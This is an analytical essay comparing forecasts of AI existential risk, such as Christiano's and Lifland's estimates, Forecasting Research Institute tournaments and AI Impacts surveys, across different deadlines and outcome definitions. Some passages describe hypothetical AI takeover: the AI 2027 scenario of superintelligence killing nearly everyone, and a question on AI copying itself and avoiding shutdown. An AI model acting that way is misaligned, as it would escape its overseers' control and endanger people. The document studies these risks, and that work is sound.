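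In the same update, the group said that all its forecasts would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, it had not been clear about whether it was forecasting what would happen or what would happen if nothing slowed AI down, and some members had been assuming the latter.

Readers therefore can't use these dates directly in Lifland's table, because its probabilities of AGI arriving in each period must account for possible slowdowns. If the 75% chance of AGI before 2040 given by the invented forecaster above assumed no slowdown, a 20% chance of a slowdown that delays AGI past 2040 would lower it to 60%. The contribution from early AGI would then fall from 43 points to about 35, even if the slowdown did nothing to make AI safer.

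A well-planned slowdown might also make AI safer. In July 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and four others published AI 2040: Plan A, which proposes an agreement, starting with the United States and China, under which each country would regulate its own AI companies in a way the others could verify. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, they give something like the plan a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. If the risk were 15% with the plan and 55% without it, a 20% chance of the plan would make the total risk 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.55, or 47%, and a 5% chance would make it 53%.

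Lifland's most recent overall figure appears to be several years old. Sizzltek Wiki's *P(doom)*, a 2025 copy of the public list of such figures, gives him about 35–40%. It cites Gooen's February 2023 interview, *Eli Lifland on Navigating the AI Alignment Landscape*, which came only five months after the forecasting thread. Lifland may have become more optimistic in those months. But 35–40% is close to his 2022 figure for takeover by 2100, so he may have been answering a narrower question. The list gives no deadline for the figure, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

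More recently, in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said that if misaligned AI did take over, the chance that it would kill all humans was under 50%. Many of the people who wrote AI 2027 had been close to 50% at the time. Lifland reasoned that keeping people alive would require very little of a superintelligence, so even a slight concern for them might be enough.

AI 2027 itself takes the other branch. Its dates show why the choice of event matters as much as the deadline. In the ending where the race continues, Lifland puts the point of no return in late 2027, when AI becomes superintelligent. The AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, after robots have built an industrial base that can run without people. He says the authors gave little thought to the exact length of that gap, but AI that already had control would have no reason to hurry. In this scenario, a forecast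 of extinction by the end of 2028 would be wrong even though humans had permanently lost control by then.

### Christiano's ten-year clock

Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center and later led research at the US AI Safety Institute, tried in April 2023 to separate these outcomes. Young (2023), in *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, reproduces the figures:

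| Outcome | Probability | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that people build; 7% by smarter AI that those systems go on to build |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% other deaths; 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

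The rows overlap, so their probabilities can't be added. Public lists put Christiano's p(doom) at 50%, close to the 46%. A third of that 46% involves neither a takeover nor the death of most people.

"Powerful AI" here means AI that could make human labour obsolete. The ten years start when people build it, so the deadline has no calendar date until then. This lets Christiano say how dangerous he thinks the technology is without saying when he expects it.

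The takeover estimate is less clearly tied to the arrival of powerful AI. It states no ten-year limit, and the 7% is for a takeover "some day further down the line". When a reader asked, Christiano said that almost all the takeover probability lies within ten years of powerful AI. The 15% also covers any takeover before human cognitive labour is obsolete, so it could include takeovers by AI that never reached that milestone.

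The time limit on deaths can also mislead. If AI takes over in year eight and most people die in year twelve, the case counts towards the 22% but not the 11%. Dividing 11% by 22% can therefore understate the share of takeovers in which most people die. Another reader gave the example that if such late deaths added 3 percentage points to the 11%, that share would be 64% instead of 50%.

Christiano's wording leaves it unclear whether his figures assume that people build powerful AI. The phrase "within 10 years of building powerful AI" suggests that they do, but he has also called them all-things-considered estimates, which suggests that they already include the chance that people never build it. As with Irving's 50%, the difference is small for anyone nearly certain that people will eventually build the AI. It becomes important only when a reader sets a date by which the AI must exist.

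The figures allow for efforts to prevent a catastrophe. Asked about a world in which nobody tried to avoid takeover, Christiano said that his 15% estimate for takeover by AI built by humans would become more like 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" describes a fully coherent scenario. This more than threefold increase is far larger than the change that any plausible doubt about whether people will ever build the AI would make.

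He also asked readers to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure. On different days he might say 33%, 50% or 66%. The calculations below keep more digits so that readers can follow them.

### The risk from AI built by 2040

To put a date on Christiano's figures, we need to know when he expected powerful AI. The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*, an interview from later in 2023, gives his timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, but does not specify the event. In the interview, host Dwarkesh Patel asks about AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures much of a star's energy. Christiano takes this to mean roughly a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

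That milestone comes later than AI that makes human labour obsolete, but perhaps not much later. To meet the 2030 date, Christiano said, AI would probably have to be doing human jobs within three or four years, leaving two or three more for the industrial expansion. He thought the milestone would come weeks or months after AI could do literally all human cognitive work. If labour-replacing AI always comes first, its probability by the same date is at least 40%. His estimates for the two dates imply an increase of 2.5 percentage points a year, so a two-year gap would raise the 40% to about 45%.

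Christiano said the numbers in his forecast were six to nine months old, and he thought the 40% might date from before the release of ChatGPT. When he worked through his current guesses aloud, they implied 60% by 2040, and he said he had no idea which number he would endorse on reflection.

The rules of probability alone don't narrow the answer much. If people will eventually build powerful AI and the chance of it by 2040 is 40%, the chance that it is built by 2040 and takes over could be anything from zero, if only later AI is dangerous, to 22%, if only earlier AI is. For irreversible damage to the future, the upper limit is 40% rather than 46%, because the chance that AI is built by 2040 and causes such damage can't exceed the chance that it is built by 2040.

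A useful estimate needs an assumption about how the danger varies with the date. The simplest is that it doesn't vary:

| Outcome | Given powerful AI | From AI built by 2040, if its chance is 40% | From AI built by 2040, if its chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 22% | 9% | 13% |
| Most humans die within 10 years | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Future irreversibly damaged within 10 years | 46% | 18% | 28% |

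Allowing two years for the difference in milestones adds about 1 percentage point to each of the first two rows and 2 points to the third. Assuming that AI is more dangerous if it arrives early has a similarly small effect. Lifland's average estimate of the risk if AGI arrives before 2040 was 56%, about an eighth higher than his overall estimate of 50%. If Christiano's risk estimate varied in the same proportion, the 9% for takeover would become 10%. Uncertainty about the arrival date has a larger effect than either adjustment, because it moves the takeover figure from 9% to 13%.

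These are still not probabilities of catastrophe by 2040. If people build powerful AI in 2039, its ten years run until 2049.

Christiano's 18% for AI built by 2040 is close to the 21 points that Lifland gave in 2022, and their overall figures of 46% and 50% are also close. They disagreed most about AI takeover, the outcome people usually have in mind when they talk about AI doom. Lifland gave takeover by 2100 a 35% chance, while Christiano gave takeover a 22% chance with no calendar deadline. The other 24 points of Christiano's 46% come from outcomes such as wars and a dystopia that people create for themselves.

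### Buterin's 12% overall and 9% by 2050

Few people give estimates for two time horizons at once. Public lists put the p(doom) of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, at 12%, citing his August 2025 appearance on Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates. His estimate was about 10% in a 2023 post that Sizzltek Wiki cites. A commenter on the forum LessWrong reports that Buterin also put the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 9% or more.

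If extinction counts as doom, the second figure is at least three quarters of the first. The commenter thinks that share is far too high and that Buterin is overconfident that a catastrophe would kill everyone and would happen soon. For comparison, he divides Christiano's 20% by Christiano's 46% and gets 43%. He then lowers this to under 30%, mainly because most humans could die without humanity going extinct.

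The 43% can't be compared directly with a forecast for 2050, as the commenter recognises, because Christiano's ten years may end after 2050. The table of AI built by 2040 can be used to convert it. With a 40% chance of arrival by 2040, AI built by then gives an 8% chance that most humans die by 2050. If the chance of arrival keeps rising by 2.5 points a year through the 2040s, and the deaths are spread evenly over the ten years after arrival, AI built in that decade adds 0.25 × 0.20 × 0.5, or 2.5 points, for a total of 10.5%. If 70% of those cases are extinctions, the most the commenter would allow, the chance of extinction by 2050 is about 7%. With a 60% chance of arrival by 2040, it is about 10%.

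| | Overall figure | Extinction by 2050 | Share of the overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | 12% | at least 9% | at least 75% |
| Christiano, converted | 46% | 7–10% | 16–22% |
| The commenter | 60% | 10% | 17% |

The commenter's overall figure is five times Buterin's, but their figures for extinction by 2050 are almost the same. Christiano's falls in the same range, subject to all the assumptions in the conversion. An argument among the three about their headline numbers would seem to be about whether AI is likely to kill everyone in the next few decades, but they roughly agree on that. They differ on the other outcomes that might count as doom, which are extinction after 2050 and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Buterin's figures leave at most 3 percentage points for those outcomes, while the commenter's leave 50.

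A simpler explanation for Buterin's numbers is that he may have used "doom" to mean only extinction. His 12% should then be compared with Christiano's figure for extinction, which is about 14% if 70% of the 20% are extinctions, rather than with the 46%. Half to three quarters of that 14% falls before 2050, compared with at least three quarters of Buterin's 12%. The remaining difference would be small, and could arise because Buterin, in 2025, expected powerful AI somewhat sooner than Christiano did in 2023.

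If Buterin did mean "doom" to include futures that people survive, the commenter's objection is a good one, and Lifland's view of takeover makes it stronger. Someone who thinks that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill everyone less than half the time, and that extinction would come only from such a takeover, must put the chance of takeover above 18% to get a 9% chance of extinction by 2050. Their chance of doom would then also have to be above 18%, not 12%.

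## The same forecasters asked about 2030, 2050, 2100 and the next 1,000 years

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which it asked 169 participants about the horizons 2030, 2050 and 2100. Some participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI and on other threats such as nuclear war and pandemics. Good Judgment's work on Carlsmith's argument was a separate project.

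Over four stages, participants discussed the questions in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts. The institute gave prizes for good written arguments. It could not reward accuracy about 2100 because the answer won't be known for decades, so it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Under this method, participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and those who came closest scored highest. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

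### The ratio falls while the gap widens

One question was whether AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Hadshar gives the medians for 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts:

| By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 | 0.34 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 | 4.27 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.87 |

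Whether the two groups appear to agree more or less about the long run depends on whether their estimates are compared by ratio or by the gap in percentage points. Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2050 adds 0.72 points to the superforecasters' figure and 4.65 to the experts', so the gap widens. The ratio falls because the experts' estimate started 35 times as high as the superforecasters' but rose by only about 6.5 times as much.

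The size of the gap between the two groups depends on the date and the measure, and the two measures suit different purposes. Percentage points are better for deciding how much a precaution is worth. A policy that halved the risk up to 2100 would remove 6 points on the experts' figures and about 1 on the superforecasters', a difference of about 5 points. If it halved only the risk up to 2030, the difference would be less than 0.2 points. The ratio is better for judging how much evidence it would take to change someone's mind. To raise their 2030 figure to the experts', the superforecasters would need evidence about 35 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. For 2100, the evidence would need to be only about 6 times as likely.

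Superforecasters and experts seem to spread their risk over the century in similar ways and to disagree mainly about how much there is. The superforecasters put 34% of their risk for the century before 2050, and the experts put 42% of theirs there. From 2050 to 2100, the experts add five times as much risk as the superforecasters, though subtracting medians is only approximate. After 2030, there is therefore little evidence that the ratio falls because superforecasters expect the same dangers later than experts do.

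A longer horizon also doesn't always lower the ratio of experts' estimates to superforecasters'. The 20% of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave 0.46% by 2050 and 1.82% by 2100. The top 20% of experts on the same measure gave 0.5% and 3%, so the ratio rose from 1.1 to 1.6. That group had only five experts, so one or two different people could have reversed the result.

The horizon can also change which danger a group considers greater. The superforecasters' median estimate for human extinction by 2030 was ten times higher for nuclear weapons than for AI, but their median for extinction by 2100 was five times higher for AI than for nuclear weapons.

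The 2030 forecasts will be the first that anyone can check, but we would learn almost nothing about which group was right if there were no AI catastrophe by 2030. The superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.99% and the experts gave it 99.65%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003.

### The sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree.

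The eleven sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The institute chose sceptics who had argued well and seemed cooperative. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The institute found them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searching more widely for people it expected to give more than 10%.

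For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world's annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. The highest final forecast among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%. Because the institute had picked people who disagreed, the size of the gap is weak evidence about superforecasters or AI researchers in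 general.

At one participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about the next 1,000 years. The medians were now 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) summed this up as even some sceptics seeing a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. But the longer question also covered many more outcomes. Any of these six would count:

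- people deliberately use powerful AI to cause human extinction
- powerful AI deliberately causes extinction
- powerful AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect
- powerful AI, or people using it, cuts the population to below half its 2023 level without causing extinction
- median well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because people use AI to do great harm, for example by creating a surveillance state
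- median well-being falls below 4 out of 10, mainly because of AI that nobody directed to do this, for example through misalignment or accidents

The well-being score is the average rating people give their own lives in the median country, which in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7. The low score did not have to last, unlike the collapse in the original question, which had to continue for a million years. "Powerful AI" meant AI that outperforms humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Forecasters also had to assume that nothing other than AI would cause extinction.

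None of the six outcomes is AI takeover itself. An AI takeover that left most people alive and fairly content would not count under either question.

### Was it the outcome or the deadline?

The study includes two questions that fall between the narrow question and the 1,000-year one. Both keep the 2100 deadline but widen the outcome:

| AI causes | Deadline | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Gap in points |
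|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 |
| Any of the six outcomes | 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Any of the six outcomes | 3023 | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

The wider outcome accounts for most of the fall in the ratio, reducing it from 167 to under 5 with the deadline unchanged. Extending the deadline by 923 years then reduces it to 1.3. The gap in percentage points narrows only because of the later deadline. It grows from 20 points to 27 with the wider outcome, then falls to 10 with the extra years. The institute did not ask about existential catastrophe over 1,000 years, so we can't tell what effect the later deadline would have had by itself.

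The two groups also have different outcomes in mind. The sceptics' medians for 2100 add up to 6.5% for the two kinds of low well-being and about 0.06% for the three kinds of extinction. The concerned group's add up to 3% for low well-being and 15.5% for extinction, so the sceptics consider low well-being more likely than the concerned group does. Medians need not add up exactly, and the concerned group's six medians come to 23.5% rather than 35%, but the contrast between the groups is too large for that to matter.

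The forecasts for the years after 2100 have no such breakdown. The sceptics' 30% could therefore consist mostly of societies that are miserable for a while, and the concerned group's 40% mostly of extinction. If so, it would be misleading to say that the two groups agree about the next 1,000 years, because their similar totals would be made up of very different outcomes.

### Do the sceptics just expect slower change?

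Rosenberg and colleagues point to the way each group spreads its risk over time:

| One of the six outcomes occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100–2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in the 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

They conclude that the concerned group concentrates its risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, but their 70% for "never" leaves only 30%. The groups are either ten points apart or level, depending on which total one uses.

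The dates they gave for a loss of human dominance also fit this reading. The median concerned participant gave 2045 as the year when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median sceptic gave 2450. Sceptics argued that companies take longer than expected to deploy new technology and that AI would need much better robots to seize resources in the physical world. One sceptic, given the alias James, said that asking about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century would have produced a substantially different view of the risk.

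The tournament's follow-up survey on extinction given AGI by 2070 also offers some support. Moving the deadline for extinction from 2100 to 2200 reduced the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates from 6 to 2.3, and the gap from 5 percentage points to 4. Unlike the 1,000-year result, this comparison keeps the outcome and the condition the same. However, the question as Hadshar quotes it did not require AI to cause the extinction, so part of the rise in the superforecasters' estimate may come from other dangers in the extra century.

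The sceptics and the concerned group gave powerful AI similar chances of arriving by 2100, at 90% and 88%. If an AI-caused existential catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its chance of powerful AI gives 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group, which is still about 170 times as high. The sceptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did that people would develop powerful AI without widely deploying it, at 20% against 4%. Even if powerful AI is also widely deployed, the concerned group's figure is about 140 times as high.

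So if slower change explains the disagreement, the slow change must come after powerful AI exists. The sceptics' medians imply about 350 years between its arrival and the end of human dominance, and three of them answered "never". Their reasons included a long tail of important tasks that AI still couldn't do. The Forecasting Research Institute, in its summary of the study, lists the reason for this long interval as an open question.

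About half of the roughly 40 points of risk in the sceptics' three periods falls before 2200, some 250 years before their median date for AI becoming dominant, so much of what worries them seems not to depend on AI being dominant. Their risk is also uneven over time, at about 10 points per century before 2100, 12 in the following century and 2.4 per century after that.

The forecasters also estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, several times the highest rate in recent history. The sceptics' median was 2% and the concerned group's was 43%, so the two groups expect different speeds of change. But only five of the eleven sceptics thought such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely. Four saw no effect and two thought it would lower the risk. These answers are an imperfect test of how the sceptics would respond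 to fast change, because the question excluded output from AI outside human control. Such growth would therefore be evidence that people could control AI, as well as that AI progress was fast.

Another question was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. The answer was expected to narrow the disagreement between the groups more than the answer to any other question about 2030, but only by about 5% for the typical pair. If evaluators did find this, Blake, the sceptic in that pair, would move from an estimate of 0.20% to 0.22%, while Yael, the concerned participant, would move from 22.9% to 30.5%, leaving them further apart. Two other sceptics would react far more strongly, one rising from 0.5% to 5% and the other from 0.02% to 5%.

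The sceptics' expectation of slower change therefore explains some of their views, and perhaps most of the views of people like James. Something else must explain the views of Blake and of the sceptics who would not react to explosive growth. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups also disagree about how often AI would develop goals that lead to human extinction and how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone. Those disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the dates.

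### How the early forecasts did

Superforecasters did expect slower progress in AI, and so far they have been wrong about it. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the outcomes on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, while domain experts had given them 24.6%. One of the four was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI reached in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

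Across all 38 questions, which included climate technology and nuclear weapons, the groups were about equally accurate. The institute also found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views of the long-run risks, so the results don't show that the experts' higher risk figures deserve more trust. A sceptic whose low figure depends on slow progress should still raise it after these results, but a sceptic who expects AI to have harmless goals has much less reason to.

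### The institute's questions in 2026

The institute now surveys a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). It also asks superforecasters and the public many of the same questions.

In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters gave almost the same dates for AGI. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because these years are conditional, the experts' figures imply a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% only around 2058. The tournament's superforecasters had given a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, although the definition was different and so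 were some of the forecasters.

From May to June the panel returned to the tournament's outcome, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years because of AI. This time the forecasts were conditional on how fast AI progresses by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians, shown here beside those of the tournament's AI experts:

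| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Gap in points | AI experts in 2022, no scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 | 12% |

The institute describes rapid progress as raising the risk roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. At later dates, the gap in percentage points again widens while the ratio falls.

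Getting an unconditional forecast from this table would require the experts' probabilities for each scenario, including anything between slow and rapid. An earlier survey gave a figure of 23% for rapid progress, but this is not the probability of that scenario. After a reader's criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* clarified that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to judge it rapid, so multiplying the 10% by 23% would be a mistake.

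Without those probabilities, we can't say whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022. Even with rapid progress, the new panel's estimate of 10% by 2100 is below the tournament's 12%, but the tournament's experts included researchers who specialise in existential risk. The 2030 figures are also hard to compare because the 2022 forecasts covered about eight years and the 2026 forecasts covered less than five.

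The new medians show that different expectations about the speed of AI progress could account for a large disagreement. For 2050 and 2100, the experts' slow-progress figures of 1% and 2% are close to the superforecasters' figures from 2022, and their rapid-progress figures of 5% and 10% are close to the AI experts' figures from that year. Two people who accept the same conditional forecasts could therefore disagree about as much as those groups did, if one were sure of slow progress and the other of rapid progress.

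Superforecasters now expect AGI about as early as experts do, so their forecasts for the rapid scenario would show how much of the two groups' earlier disagreement was about the speed of AI progress. The institute asked superforecasters for those forecasts, but its summary gives only the experts' medians. The summary does compare the groups on a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

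## Surveys of AI researchers in 2023 and AI safety leaders in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave the same people several deadlines, whereas in October 2023 the research group AI Impacts gave some AI researchers a 100-year deadline and others no deadline. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and offered them $50 each, and 15% of those it reached took part.

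Almost every respondent answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. One assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The other question had three versions, and each respondent saw one of them, picked at random. Two of those versions differ only in the deadline:

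| Outcome | Deadline | HLMI assumed? | People | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | No | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same | Within 100 years | No | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| HLMI's long-run impact is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | None | Yes | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

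AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In an October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, it promised to publish the results soon. They were still unpublished in March 2026, so the creator of a Manifold prediction market on them, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), extended the market's deadline.

### What the 100-year limit changed

The time limit left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points. Chance could explain the difference in means. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives standard deviations of 23 and 22 points for the two groups, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −0.3 to 3.9 points. Chance is a less likely explanation for the change in the share of people who gave at least 10%, which fell by 6 points, with an interval of about 1 to 11. So the time limit probably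 did lower some people's answers.

Rounding is one reason the median might not change. People tend to give small probabilities as 1%, 5% or 10%, so someone whose estimate falls from 5.5% to 4.5% may write "5%" both times. On the question about HLMI's long-run impact, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in the 2022 survey to 9% in the 2023 survey, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. But the median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016.

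More worryingly, respondents may have written "5%" just to mean "small". In another study, college graduates gave answers nearly a million times lower when researchers first showed them the odds of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that this affected its own results much, because someone with a tiny probability in mind would more naturally write 0% or 1%. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents.

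No respondent saw both the dated and the undated version. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should hold similar views on average, and AI Impacts can reasonably infer that the typical researcher puts the risk for all time at 5% or more. But we can't tell whether a deadline would make many people lower their figures slightly or a few people lower them a lot.

The hundred-year limit would also change little if researchers expected the dangerous AI to arrive well before 2123, when the limit ends. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast puts the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) uses the same curve to put the chance by 2110 at 80%. If HLMI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives and does its damage quickly, the limit removes less than a fifth of the risk. The mean would then fall from 16.2% to no lower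 than 13%, which is consistent with the 14.4% in the table.

Other respondents gave much later dates for a very similar milestone. AI Impacts asked them when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116. With those dates, the limit would cut the mean to between 8% and 10%. The answers researchers actually gave fit the earlier dates better, but researchers may also have been thinking of catastrophes caused by AI that falls short of full automation.

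Grace and colleagues do not know why the two sets of dates are about 70 years apart. One difference is that people answering the HLMI question had to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their dates are conditional, and unconditional dates would be somewhat later.

The catastrophe might also come long after HLMI. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. A catastrophe thirty years after 2047 would still come more than forty years before the limit.

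Or researchers may already have had a time limit in mind. Someone asked about "future AI advances" probably pictures the coming decades, in which case adding "within the next 100 years" would not change their answer.

The third version of the question makes it hard to choose between these explanations. In that version, 661 people estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. That is a narrower event than the same outcome from any AI advance, so its probability should be no higher. But the median answer was 10% and the mean was 19.4%, 3.2 points above the mean for the broader question. The 2022 survey produced the same pattern. Naming a cause in the question raised the mean by more than adding a deadline lowered it, so the 1.8-point difference is a poor measure of how much risk researchers see after 2123.

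### What assuming HLMI changed

The mean probability of catastrophe was 9% in estimates that assumed HLMI will exist, compared with 16.2% in estimates that allowed for the chance that it won't. If most of the danger comes from HLMI, the first figure should be the higher one.

One person could hardly hold both averages as beliefs about the same outcome. If they give HLMI an 80% chance of ever existing, their 9% risk given HLMI contributes 7.2 percentage points to the total. The other 9 points must come from the 20% chance that HLMI never exists, so the risk in that case would have to be 45%, five times the risk given HLMI.

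The two questions probably measure different things. For the HLMI question, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". They gave an average of 18% to "on balance bad", and some may have put permanent disempowerment there. Having to give probabilities to good outcomes may also have lowered the share they gave to the worst one. Grace and colleagues take the similar answers to the two questions as a sign that "extremely bad" mostly meant extinction or disempowerment. The medians support that, but the means differ by 7 points.

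Nearly all respondents answered both questions, and AI Impacts has published the anonymised data, so anyone can compare each person's two answers. That would rule out differences between respondents, but not the effect of the questions' different wording. To measure the effect of the condition, researchers would have to ask the same question about extinction or disempowerment with and without the words "assuming that HLMI will exist".

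The answers also don't separate extinction from disempowerment, as AI Impacts acknowledges, though it sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the estimated risk. They don't show when respondents expect the risk to occur, either. A researcher who gave 14% for the next hundred years might have put nearly all of it in the 2030s or after 2080.

### The Summit on Existential Security

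In February 2026, the organisers of an event for leaders in the study of existential risk surveyed attendees. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and the latest date any respondent gave for that 50% chance was 2045. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical work, better and more cheaply than people. Some respondents said their dates would be earlier for computer work alone.

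The risk question did not mention AI. One respondent attributed most of their figure to other effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about disempowerment. One would not apply the term to a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Some of the spread from 5% to 95% therefore comes from differences in how respondents defined the outcome.

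In the strongest criticism, one commenter said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular set of ideas, which the commenter thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. The commenter added that the reading list promoted some of the same ideas. The organisers replied that an event about existential risk will naturally attract people worried about it, and that many attendees had probably answered before doing the reading. They also acknowledged that counting only those who agreed to publication could introduce further bias.

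Selection affects the group's date estimates as well as its risk estimates. As another commenter pointed out, people who think AGI is far off have less reason to become AI safety leaders. People who worry mainly about the harms of today's AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend. So we can't treat this group's median of 2033 as the date AI experts in general expect.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how much estimates can depend on who is asked. It reports a survey of people attending an event at Harvard, who answered a version of a question AI Impacts had put to AI researchers. Neither question set a deadline. The attendees' mean estimate before the event began was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The attendees were self-selected, but the Harvard question also had an extra parenthesis containing the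 word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, and was asked after two more years of AI progress.

### How much of the gap is about arrival dates?

The summit's mean of 34% is more than twice the 14.4% that researchers gave for the next hundred years, although the researchers' deadline is 23 years later. Their later arrival dates might explain part of the difference. Dividing each mean by the chance that the AI arrives before the deadline gives a ceiling on the average risk given arrival:

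| Group | Mean risk | AI arrives by the deadline | Mean risk given arrival, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, using dates for every task | 14.4% by 2123 | about 80% | 18% |
| Researchers, using dates for every occupation | 14.4% by 2123 | about 50% | 29% |
| Summit attendees | 34% by 2100 | 98%, assumed | 35% |

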